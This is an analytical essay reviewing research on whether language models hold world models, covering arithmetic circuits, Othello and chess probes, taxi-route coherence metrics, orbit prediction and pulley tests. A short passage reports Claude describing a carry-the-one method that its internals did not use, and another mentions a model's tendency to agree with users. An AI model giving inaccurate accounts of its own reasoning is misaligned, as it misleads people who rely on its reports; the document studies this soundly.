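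A program could add two-digit numbers by looking up each sum in a table or by using the school method of adding column by column. The table has no entry for 347 + 238, while the school method just needs another column and gives 585. Suppose an unknown program answers all 8,100 two-digit problems correctly but fails on 347 + 238. If it could read the longer numbers and had room for the answer, it wasn't using the school method, or at least not the general version, but its 8,100 two-digit answers are still correct.

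However, whether the success survives depends on how it was described. Failing at 347 + 238 is irrelevant to the claim that the program can add two-digit numbers, but if the claim was that it "can add", meaning any whole numbers, the failure refutes both the claim and the explanation. People who argue about LLMs seldom state the range. A defender may say that a model can do mathematics, then claim only that it passed an exam when somebody finds a sum it gets wrong. Kreinin's concession is safe only if both sides agree on the range before they look at the failure.

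The failure doesn't show that the program was using a table, either. An old adding machine with two columns of keys does carry, but nobody can enter 347 on it. An experimenter has to look more closely at two-digit sums to tell this machine from the table. Deleting the table's entry for 47 + 38 spoils only that sum, while breaking the machine's carrying mechanism spoils all 3,645 sums in which the units come to ten or more.

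If the program is a network that learned from examples, an easier test is to leave some sums out of its training and try it on those. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a small network learning clock arithmetic that seemed only to have memorised its sums until a researcher left it training over a holiday. When the researcher returned, the network's accuracy on sums it had never seen had risen sharply. Testing it only on the sums it already knew would not have revealed its switch to a general method.

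As with the Pentium, a rare failure can reveal a lot about a mechanism. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) mentions a tiny network, built by Quirke and Barez, that added five-digit numbers but failed on cases such as 77778 + 22222. In that sum, the units add up to 10, and the carry has to pass through four columns that each add up to 9. Only about one five-digit sum in 22,000 has a chain that long, so a random test of a thousand sums would probably miss it. The network could still fairly be called good at five-digit addition, but it would be wrong to explain its accuracy by the school method, because passing on a carry is part of that method.

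### What researchers found inside real models

The language models that researchers have examined most closely use neither a table nor the school method to do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four LLMs, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, solve short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced one component's activity with its activity during a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far this shifted the answer. The components that mattered formed a small circuit, which accounted for about 96% of the smaller Llama 3's performance on problems it got right.

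About 200 neurons in each of the circuit's later layers did the computation, and most of them responded to simple patterns. One was active in subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of certain answers, and the model answered 158 because enough of these small increases went to that number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rules of thumb.

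To check this, they switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. On average, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and fell less on other problems. Damaging a plain lookup table wouldn't produce errors that follow patterns such as "the first number is even".

So a critic who showed that the model doesn't use the school method, and concluded that it was looking up answers, would also have been wrong. Failures alone would probably not have led anyone to the bag of heuristics. When Nikankin and colleagues examined the problems the model got wrong, they expected fewer relevant neurons to be active. They found more on average, but the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker.

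These models read a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas the school method works digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. In Queloz and Beckmann's account, the first path arrived at a number near 92 and the second at one ending in 5, and only 95 meets both conditions. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

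The model gave the right answer but misdescribed its method, so its explanation of the success was refuted even though it hadn't failed at the task. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but has to learn to do it "in its head" without such help. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be artifacts of its tools. The evidence for the two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model does nothing like carrying.

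On the two-path account, the rough estimate has to be within five of the true answer, or combining it with the last digit will give the wrong number. Around 100 that means an error of at most 5%, but around 1,000 it means at most 0.5%. Unless the estimates get more precise as the numbers grow, the model's answers to larger sums should start to be ten too high or ten too low, with the right last digit. Forgetting to carry from the units in the school method also gives a total that is ten too low, but never one that is ten too high. A collection of wrong answers could help to decide between the two explanations, provided it included every wrong answer and not just a selection of them.

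### More general methods, and their range

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) found that a Llama model uses something closer to a general method to reason about months, weekdays and hours. To work out "eight months after June", the model turned June into 6, added 8 to get 14, and converted 14 to February in its later layers. It used the same 28 neurons for this as for ordinary sums. As Queloz and Beckmann explain, the researchers had expected it to use an internal circle with twelve positions.

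Those neurons represent a number by its position on several circles, like clock hands that go round every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. On the five-step circle, 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, and the other circles distinguish these numbers. Queloz and Beckmann regard this as a general and reliable method, which gives some reason to trust the model on additions nobody has tested. That may be too generous, because all six circles return to their starting points after 100 steps, so 14 and 114 fall in the same place on every circle. Something else in the network has to supply the hundreds, and the circles alone justify trust only over a limited range.

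*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports an experiment much like the test with 347 + 238, using a small Llama model with extra training in arithmetic. Improving how the model represented numbers didn't stop its accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits. The paper also points out that longer numbers test both whether the model can represent the number and whether it can apply the procedure. A collapse on long sums therefore counts against a general procedure only if the model can represent the long numbers.

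### When several mechanisms coexist

The second step of the argument assumes that whatever produces the answers on S also produces the answer on V. A person who adds by the school method will probably use it on the next sum too, but an LLM may use a different mechanism on the next question.

Queloz and Beckmann call LLMs "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality run side by side and can assist, replace or drown out one another. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues that found several methods working at once even in small, fully trained networks that did clock arithmetic.

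Mechanisms in larger models can conflict. Research that Queloz and Beckmann review found a circuit that correctly classifies arguments as valid or invalid from their form alone. Other parts of the network respond to the plausibility of the statements and can outweigh this circuit. The argument "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" is valid, given that apples exist, but the model is less likely to accept it than a similar argument about apples and fruit.

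A failure on V therefore shows that M didn't control the answer to V. It doesn't show that M is missing from the network, and M may still produce the successes on S. Kreinin's conclusion is about what caused the successes, so he needs a reason to think that the same mechanism produced both the successes and the failure. He has one in his chess game, because nothing changed between the sensible replies and the missing knight except that the position became less familiar. But the network might also switch to a different mechanism when the position is unfamiliar.

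Researchers can test whether a model failed because unreliable mechanisms overrode a sound one. Without such a test, a defender could use this explanation to excuse any failure. Rai and colleagues studied language models that couldn't match brackets correctly because unreliable mechanisms outweighed the reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. If the change had made no difference, the explanation would have been much less plausible.

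Looking inside the network can mislead too. Chen and colleagues (2026), whose work Queloz and Beckmann also describe, searched GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, for a small circuit that could do a certain task by itself. They repeated the search twenty times with a penalty for reusing connections, and found several circuits with little overlap. So if a known good circuit is inactive on V, another good circuit may still have produced the answer. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "localisation fallacy" for concluding that no good circuit did.

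A defender can also keep M by restricting it to a domain. Queloz and Beckmann interpret the Llama 3 results this way, as evidence of rules of thumb that become active only for numbers within certain ranges. The restriction is reasonable if there is independent evidence of where the boundary lies. For instance, the smaller Llama 3 represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so someone could predict that a method that works on single tokens will fail above 1,000, and then test the prediction. But if the domain is just the questions the model has already got right, the claim about M predicts nothing and no failure can refute it.

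### Methods that people don't use

Critics sometimes also reject an explanation because the model's method isn't the human one. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that when a model does as well as people or better, any real difference in strategy is evidence that its solution isn't general. They think the important question is whether the method extends to new cases. A model that relied on a giant table of sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because the table doesn't extend to new sums, but an unfamiliar algorithm might be perfectly general. Pocket calculators, for example, can add even though they work in binary.

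Kreinin's complaint about the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 comes close to this mistake, but his chess example doesn't, because the model played badly by any standard.

The method Claude used to add 36 and 59 shows why resemblance to people is a poor test of understanding. It combined two heuristics, a rough estimate and a calculation using only the last digits. Neither is enough alone, since the last digits leave 18 possible sums of two-digit numbers, but together they can give an exact answer. Queloz and Beckmann call inferring a lack of understanding from the use of a heuristic the "heuristic exclusion fallacy", because the heuristic may be one part of a sound method. They contrast such a method with that of a schoolchild who adds whenever a problem contains the word "more". If told that Tom has five apples, two more than Ann, and asked how many Ann has, the child answers seven, and nothing else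 in the child's method corrects the mistake.

Parts of Claude's addition method also work well outside written sums. Researchers who traced the method found that the component for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a list of scientific references, where it helped predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering started from 1959. When they replaced it with the component for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should. A memorised list of sums in the form "36 + 59 =" would not help much with predicting the year.

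The errors of an unfamiliar method are harder to predict in practice. We know from long experience where people go wrong when they add by the school method, but someone has to search for the problems an LLM gets wrong. That is a good reason to look for failures even when the average score is high.

### The theory of word statistics has to take risks too

A blunder can refute the claim that a model tracks the board without confirming that the model works by word statistics. It confirms the second claim only if word statistics predicted that blunder, or at least made it more likely than other explanations did. Critics tend to treat the refutation itself as confirmation.

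The usual slogan that an LLM is "just predicting the next token" would fit a legal move as well as an illegal one. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that people apply such explanations in retrospect, and that the explanations are too uninformative to predict what a model will and won't do. They also ask that such an explanation compete with the one it is meant to replace. If a model says it is in pain, its training on people's reports of pain may fully explain the words, leaving little for real pain to explain. But a description of someone's neurons doesn't obviously compete with an explanation in terms of their beliefs, and next-token prediction may likewise be compatible with a world model.

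In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues gave a version of the explanation that could be proved wrong. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter. Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, because the rule is the same for every message. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the messages that were probable sequences of words, but only 13% of the improbable ones.

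That supports the theory, since a model that simply applied the cipher's rule should have done about equally well on both. But 13% is far too high for a system that relied only on which sentences are common, because such a system would almost never produce an improbable sentence word for word. GPT-4 seems to have been using something like the rule, with a strong bias towards familiar text.

McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare variants of familiar tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still did better, and needed less reasoning, when the answer or the task was probable. The predicted effect had persisted despite a change in training that might have removed it, though both studies are now old and the effect may be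 smaller in current models.

Kreinin's chess game would support the word-statistics explanation in the same way if someone showed that a model makes more errors as positions become rarer, after controlling for their complexity. His weak moves were a rough attempt at this, but two games, with no comparison to familiar positions of equal complexity, can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

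### The same argument applied to people

People can explain that a number's last digit determines whether it is odd or even. If they always followed that rule, 798 would be as easy to judge as 400. Yet Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier work by Lupyan in which people took longer to judge that 798 is even, and often mistook it for odd. Some who classified it correctly still said that 798 is "less even" than 400.

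Kreinin's argument implies that people don't simply apply the rule they can state, or that something interferes when they do. That seems right, but it would be absurd to conclude that they can't tell odd from even, because most of their answers are correct and they can check the others.

Studdiford and Lupyan's own experiment on everyday reasoning gives a more extreme example. When people read that coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% recognised that the coffee would get colder. Fewer than 1% recognised this about stew when it replaced coffee in the same sentences. Someone consulting a mental model of the kitchen should treat the two alike, though readers may naturally assume that the stew is about to go on the stove.

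Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the cause inside language models that make similar errors, since they couldn't look for it inside people. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded to the relation in a sentence, such as "north of" as opposed to "south of", and others to the particular objects, such as a painting or a mountain. In gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers were most like people's, switching off the heads that responded to objects greatly reduced the resemblance. Switching off the heads that responded to relations reduced it less than switching off heads at random.

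Studdiford and Lupyan don't conclude from this that LLMs lack world models, and they couldn't inspect the most accurate models at all.

Human errors therefore don't protect a model from Kreinin's argument, which works on people too.

### From an Olympiad medal to a world model of mathematics

Libraryofbabel reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring a world model of mathematics from a gold medal. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model scored 35 out of 42 points, just enough for gold.

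The argument that a language model has a world model because it succeeds at a task is better as an inference to the best explanation than as a deduction. Success doesn't prove that the model has a world model, because other things may also lead to success, just as correct two-digit sums don't prove that a program carries digits. As an inference to the best explanation, the argument's strength depends on how poorly the other explanations account for the success.

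Stored solutions explain Olympiad success very poorly, because the organisers set new problems and keep them secret until the contest. Shallow cues also explain success here less well than they would on most tests. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which GPT-2 learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It was usually right, but it relied partly on the names of actors, and swapping a name often reversed its verdict. A review can only be classed as favourable or unfavourable, so a shallow cue can get many reviews right. An Olympiad solution is a whole proof, and graders check its steps, so it's hard to see what shallow cue could produce one that passes.

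The remaining explanation is that the models combined familiar techniques. Libraryofbabel counted that as having a world model of mathematics, and by that definition the models clearly had one. But then saying they had a world model only restates the medal result, and gives no reason to expect them to succeed at any other kind of mathematics.

Grzankowski and colleagues think that explaining a success by an ability has the advantage of predicting other behaviour. A person who can prove a theorem can usually also explain the proof, find a mistake in a faulty version and say what would change if one condition were dropped. An LLM can more easily have some of these skills without the others. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained the rhyme scheme ABAB, where the first and third lines rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", but when asked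 whether those two words rhyme, it correctly answered no. The researchers who reported this called it "Potemkin understanding", after the Russian minister's fake villages. Queloz and Beckmann reply that something must be behind the façade, since two of the three answers were right.

Kreinin suspected that unusual questions would make the models fail badly and show that what they had learned wasn't mathematics, but said he wasn't the person to write them. Libraryofbabel asked a sceptic what sort of example would change their mind. A suitable test would start with problems the model has already solved. The tester changes one condition in half of them so that the statement to prove becomes false, then mixes the altered problems with the rest. A model that keeps track of what follows from what should prove the true statements and find counterexamples to the false ones. If it mainly fits problems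 to familiar patterns of proof, it should often "prove" both. The prompt has to warn that some statements are false, because otherwise a tendency to agree with the user could explain the bad proofs.

If the model failed the test, it would still have solved the five Olympiad problems, but libraryofbabel would need a different explanation of how it solved them. If it passed, libraryofbabel's current explanation would be better supported, but only for the kind of mathematics in the test. Olympiad problems require no calculus and cover little of what students learn in a mathematics degree.

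## Experiments on models that perform well but represent their domain incoherently

A claim that a network has learned a domain implies predictions about thousands of cases. An experimenter can test a random sample of them to measure how often they fail, rather than pick out absurd answers. Vafa, Chen and colleagues used this approach in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) and found networks that almost never made an illegal move, but whose predictions about a place depended on the route that led there.

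### Same place, same continuations

The method works for any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. On a street map, the states are junctions and the moves are turns.

In a simple example, four junctions sit at the corners of a square, with two-way streets along every side except the north. A driver starts at the south-west corner, and a neural network receives only the list of turns.

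Both "north, south, east" and "east, north, south" take the driver to the south-east corner, so any route that is legal after one must be legal after the other. If the network allows "west, north" after the first but not after the second, it isn't treating the two endpoints as the same place.

The route "north" leads to the north-west corner, and "east, north" leads to the north-east corner. South is the only legal turn at both corners, so the next turn can't show whether the network distinguishes them. The sequence "south, east" can, because it is legal only from the north-west corner.

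The Myhill-Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out in the late 1950s, makes this idea general. Put two histories s and t in the same group if, for every continuation x,

s followed by x is legal ⇔ t followed by x is legal.

If a domain has finitely many states, its legal histories fall into finitely many groups, and the smallest set of states that accounts for the rules has one state per group. The example has four groups, one for each corner. A network that has recovered the map must allow the same continuations after any two histories in the same group, and different continuations after histories from different groups.

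Vafa and colleagues turned these requirements into scores from 0 to 1:

- Compression precision is the share of pairs of histories leading to the same state after which the network allows the same continuations.
- Distinction recall concerns histories that lead to different states. It is the share of the continuations that really separate those states, such as "south, east" above, that the network allows after the right history and rules out after the other.
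- Distinction precision is the share of the differences the network makes between such histories that are real.

Researchers usually use a simpler test, which checks whether the network's preferred next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that this test can badly mislead, using a version of Connect 4 that continues until the board is full. With seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions but has a distinction recall of 0.

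### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, and used records of where taxis picked up and dropped off passengers there. They generated routes as lists of compass directions and trained transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, to predict the next direction. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and one on random walks.

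All three networks seemed excellent. Given a new start and destination, they produced a valid route at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest. The table gives their other scores. For the last three columns, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal turn, with the stated probability at each step.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Possible routes, 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
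|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The 69% success rate makes the network look better at handling detours than it was. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so if the test routes were similar, only about a third of them would have included a detour at the 1% rate. Nearly a third of the routes failed, so the network apparently got lost almost every time it had to leave its chosen route.

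The network trained on random routes did far better. Its larger training set can't fully explain this, because the network trained on traffic routes had over ten times as much data as the one trained on shortest routes and did no better. A more likely reason is that a network trained only on efficient routes gains little from learning where an odd turn would lead. If so, Kreinin's phrase "happy accidents" doesn't fit what these networks learned.

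Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their program started with the real junctions and added real streets wherever it could, adding a false street only when a route was otherwise impossible. The map for the network trained on random routes had streets that started in one direction and ended up in another, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and inserted random errors at the same rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the false streets didn't come from occasional errors in writing down directions.

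But the flyovers could have come from a network that represented the streets correctly and lost track of its position. If it placed itself three blocks too far east and gave directions from there, the program would have to draw a flyover to connect the two places. The drawing therefore doesn't settle whether the network was wrong about the streets or about where it was.

### How much incoherence a low score means

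The compression score is strict. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after one history and checked whether it also allowed every turn in them after the other history. A single disallowed turn reduced the pair's score to 0. If the continuations averaged 30 turns, each check covered about 900 turns, and one discrepancy in every 1,300 would be enough to lower the average score to 0.50. So the network trained on random routes may have been consistent at the great majority of turns. This fits its performance under detours and its perfect compression score when the researchers compared only single next turns.

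The scores also depend on what counts as allowing a turn. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues had to set a minimum, and they chose 1%. Lowering it to 0.01% raises the compression precision of the network trained on random routes from 0.50 to 0.79, and its distinction recall is still 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression precision reaches 0.99 but recall falls to 0.11, because the network now allows many impossible turns. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every setting they tried. That's true, but its scores at 0.01% indicate a much better map than its compression precision at 1% does.

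Balogh and Jelasity object that the minimum is ad hoc. They avoided it in their chess study by looking only at the move a network rates highest. They also point out that no general method can learn exactly the legal sequences of a language from examples alone, even for quite simple languages. The most we can hope for is a network that makes only legal moves, though it may never make some of them.

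Their networks came close to this on ordinary tests. Those trained on the largest collections of games gave legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. An opponent that chose its moves to provoke an illegal reply was tested against one of these networks, which had learned from 16 million human games. It succeeded in about 39% of games after familiar openings and 86% after each side had first made 30 random legal moves. Even an opponent that moved at random got an illegal reply in 50% of games after the random openings, compared with 11% after familiar ones. Kreinin tried something similar with his weak moves, but this experiment also includes a comparison with familiar positions.

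### Othello and seating plans

Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that another team had trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and the other on artificial games made of random legal moves. Both chose legal moves almost perfectly. The championship network had a compression precision of 0.00, a distinction precision of 0.65 and a distinction recall of 0.27. The other network scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, which shows that a network can pass the test.

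When 10% of the moves were replaced at random, the championship network completed only 5% of its games legally, while the network trained on artificial games completed 97%. This counts against the possibility that the championship network represents terrible moves as legal but gives them less than 1% probability because the good players it imitates avoid them. If that were the explanation, the network would still play legally after someone else made the terrible moves.

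The success of the second network counts against Marcus's claim that such systems never induce a proper world model of anything. But the scores measure only its outputs. A program that keeps a diagram of the board would score the same as one that works out each square from the list of moves when needed, so distinguishing them requires measurements inside the network.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general LLMs with puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating plans that the clues leave open. "Ann is in seat 1" and "Ben is in seat 2" leave the same single plan as "Cat is in seat 3" and "Ann is two seats from Cat", so any further statement consistent with one pair of clues must be consistent with the other.

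GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the whole plan, but its compression precision was only 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. A version of Qwen had the highest compression precision, 0.53, according to the paper's table, although the paper reports in its text that no model exceeded 40%.

GPT-4 could have scored 0.21 while judging most statements correctly. The researchers tried five further statements on each pair of histories and counted a single inconsistent verdict as failure, so a model that judged 84% of statements correctly, with independent mistakes, would score about 0.21. Deciding whether a statement is compatible with several seating arrangements that are still possible may also be harder than solving a puzzle with only one. GPT-4 was clearly less reliable than its perfect score on the ordinary puzzles suggested, but the result is equally consistent with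 an unreliable model of the seats and with no model.

### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton later explained that shape with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa, two of his earlier co-authors and Peter Chang, describes a network that can do roughly what Kepler did and examines whether it has also found Newton's law.

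The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. It did this very well for solar systems it had never seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

Then they asked about forces. By Newton's law, the force between the sun and a planet is

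F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network further training on the correct forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and had it predict the others. Its predictions were poor. A very simple program that received the planets' true masses, relative positions and velocities, and the same 1% of the forces, did well.

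To find out what law, if any, the network was following, the researchers trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This technique searches through combinations of simple functions for a formula that fits the numbers. Across five samples of solar systems, it produced five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers did the same with the simple program's predictions, they recovered Newton's law every time.

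The paper concludes that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five results are good evidence that the network hadn't learned one simple law, but much weaker evidence that it had learned five, because a search for short formulas always returns a formula, even if the numbers don't follow one.

A more serious objection is that the network had little chance to learn some of the quantities in Newton's law. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit when its star is vastly heavier, so the original training data contained almost no information about it. Anticipating a similar objection, the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, but still didn't recover Newton's law. Unknown masses also can't explain the poor predictions for our own solar system, because the researchers rescaled the forces separately for each planet in that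 test.

Because the extra training also changes the network, the experiment measures how readily the network uses Newton's quantities on a new task. A network might conceivably use them to predict orbits without being able to apply them to forces.

The paper turns this readiness into a general test of what it calls inductive bias, the kind of pattern a system tends to assume when it has few examples. In Othello, the researchers randomly assigned each board a 0 or a 1 and trained a network on 100 examples. A network that generalises from the board should give the same answer for different lists of moves that lead to the same board. They repeated this with 100 random assignments and scored the results so that 1 was perfect and 0 was no better than an uninformative model.

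One transformer trained on Othello preferred legal moves 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 on giving the same answer for identical boards and 0.62 on distinguishing different boards, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play legally apparently did not make the transformer more likely to generalise from the board.

The paper also suggests that the network had instead learned enough of the board to play legally, without much of the rest. The network was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. When networks trained to write out the whole board got it wrong, their boards often still had exactly the right legal moves.

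But in the same paper, after further training to say which colour had more pieces on the board, the Othello transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without Othello training. It must have carried over some useful information about the board. A similar network had also passed the 2024 test almost perfectly. So researchers can reach quite different verdicts on an Othello network's world model using two reasonable tests based on the states of the game, because one concerns legal continuations and the other concerns how the network learns something new.

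The researchers also tested three general reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law presumably appears many times in each model's training data, so the models probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems and had no version in which the models were told what the numbers meant, so it is weak evidence for a claim about LLMs in general.

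### Counting pulleys

A set of pulley experiments gives a more detailed picture of a limited world model in general-purpose LLMs. A pulley system with a mechanical advantage of 2 halves the force needed to lift a weight, though the person has to pull twice as much rope. Psychologists have long used such systems to study how people imagine machines. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave LLMs pulley systems written in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, so the models received the coordinates of the ropes and pulleys but no picture.

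In the first study, four models estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 diagrams, with true values from 1 to 5. They were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five values. But their errors weren't random, since their estimates tended to rise with the true values and they ignored the width of the rope and the height of the ceiling, which don't affect mechanical advantage.

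The models seem to have estimated mechanical advantage mostly by counting pulleys. This works fairly well because systems with more pulleys usually have a higher mechanical advantage, but some pulleys only change the direction of the rope. Once Robertson and Wolff controlled for the number of pulleys and other features of the diagrams, the true mechanical advantage helped predict the estimates of only one model, GPT-4o.

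In the second study, the models compared each working system with a jumble of the same parts and chose which had the greater mechanical advantage. Counting the parts couldn't help, yet the models chose the working system 81% of the time on average. Their explanations were often wrong. GPT-4 once chose correctly but explained that the system had more pulleys and a longer rope, although both systems had the same number of pulleys and rope length is irrelevant.

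The third study replaced the jumble with a system whose parts were properly connected but passed no force to the weight. Accuracy fell to 51%. GPT-4o got 55%, slightly above chance, but it didn't tend to get the same pairs right when Robertson and Wolff swapped the left and right diagrams. They concluded that its small advantage was a statistical accident.

A yes-or-no verdict on whether the models had a world model would leave out most of these findings. The models had learned which features of a pulley system matter and could recognise a jumbled system, but they couldn't follow the force along the rope. Even the 81% may overstate what they knew, since a model could spot a jumbled system by noticing that the coordinates of the ropes and pulleys don't match.

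The third study tested only two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both far behind current models. It also had no human comparison, and most people would find it hard to tell from a page of coordinates whether a rope lifts a weight. Difficulty reading the code may therefore explain part of the failure, but the models read the same kind of code well enough to recognise the jumbled systems.

### Current reasoning models

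The taxi, orbit and Othello networks were small by current standards, and each was trained on a single domain. Their results may not carry over to LLMs, because LLMs are also trained on descriptions of streets and planets, and reasoning models can write down their position after every turn. The 2024 measures are also difficult to apply directly to commercial models, because the measures require the probability of each possible next token. For the seating puzzles, Vafa and colleagues had to ask the models for verdicts instead.

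*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports some encouraging results despite its title. Most of the four reasoning models tested, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, did reasonably well at using a structure they had to infer from the prompt. They did even better with some guidance about its shape.

Keeping track of a long series of changes is harder. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, the exact rules for changing it, and a list of up to 64 events. The models could reason at length but couldn't use tools, and had to report every cell of the final grid. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64.

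The 13% does not prove that GPT-5.6 Sol has no model of the grid. A system that handled each event correctly 97% of the time, and never recovered from a mistake, would get about 14% of the grids right after 64 events. After 16 events, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong grids had no more than five wrong cells. Its accuracy also depended on the type of event. Over the longer histories, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 79 of 96 cases when the events relabelled connected regions, but in only 17 of 96 when they made regions grow or shrink by one layer.

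Two of the other models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, got a similar share of grids exactly right after eight events. On the grids that both got wrong, Kimi's answers typically had 14 wrong cells and MiniMax's had 67.

Xu and colleagues supplied the rules and the starting grid, so they tested whether a model can keep a state up to date, not whether its training had taught it how a domain works. A model that understands every rule could still do badly on their test by making mistakes over long calculations. The two Manhattan networks trained on shortest routes, with and without traffic, had the opposite problem. They could produce long routes almost without error but usually got lost after an unexpected turn.

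## What measurements inside the network can settle

A network that plays an illegal move in a board game may have no representation of the board, a wrong one, or a correct one that had no effect on the move. Someone who sees only the move can't tell which. Kreinin and Marcus blamed illegal chess moves on a missing or defective model of the board, but neither could look inside the systems they criticised. Researchers who have a network's weights can use a probe to look for a representation of the board. They can then edit that representation to see whether the moves change, an experiment called an intervention.

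| Cause of the illegal move | Board that the probe reads | Effect of editing it |
|---|---|---|
| No representation | Little better than a guess from the list of moves | There is no board to edit |
| Wrong representation | Wrong on a square that matters, so the move looks legal | Correcting the square removes the illegal move |
| Correct representation, not used | Correct, so the move looks illegal | The move stays the same |

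### Reading and editing an Othello board

Most of the evidence comes from Othello, a game on an 8 × 8 board that begins with two black and two white discs in the centre. Players must place each disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of their own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

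Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc was a token, and the network received no information about how the squares were arranged. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship network, 0.01% for the network trained on random games and 93.29% for an untrained one. Vafa and colleagues later found that the championship network made hardly any illegal moves.

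Memorisation can't explain the 0.01% error rate. The researchers trained another network on 20 million games after removing every game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02% on games it had never seen.

The researchers ran many games through the network and recorded its activity. The network has eight layers that run in sequence, and each produces a list of 512 numbers for every move. The researchers then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a square was black, white or empty, and tested it on positions they had held back from training.

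A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, misread at least 20% of squares. A slightly more complicated probe misread only 1.7% in the network trained on random games and 9.4% in the championship network. To check that this probe wasn't working out the board by itself, the researchers tried it on a network with random weights, where it misread about 25%. The lower error rates on the trained networks must therefore have come mostly from what those networks had learned.

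That comparison also shows why a probe isn't enough. The probe read about three-quarters of the squares correctly from an untrained network that almost always chose illegal moves. The network's activity contained some information about the board simply because the network had received the list of moves as input.

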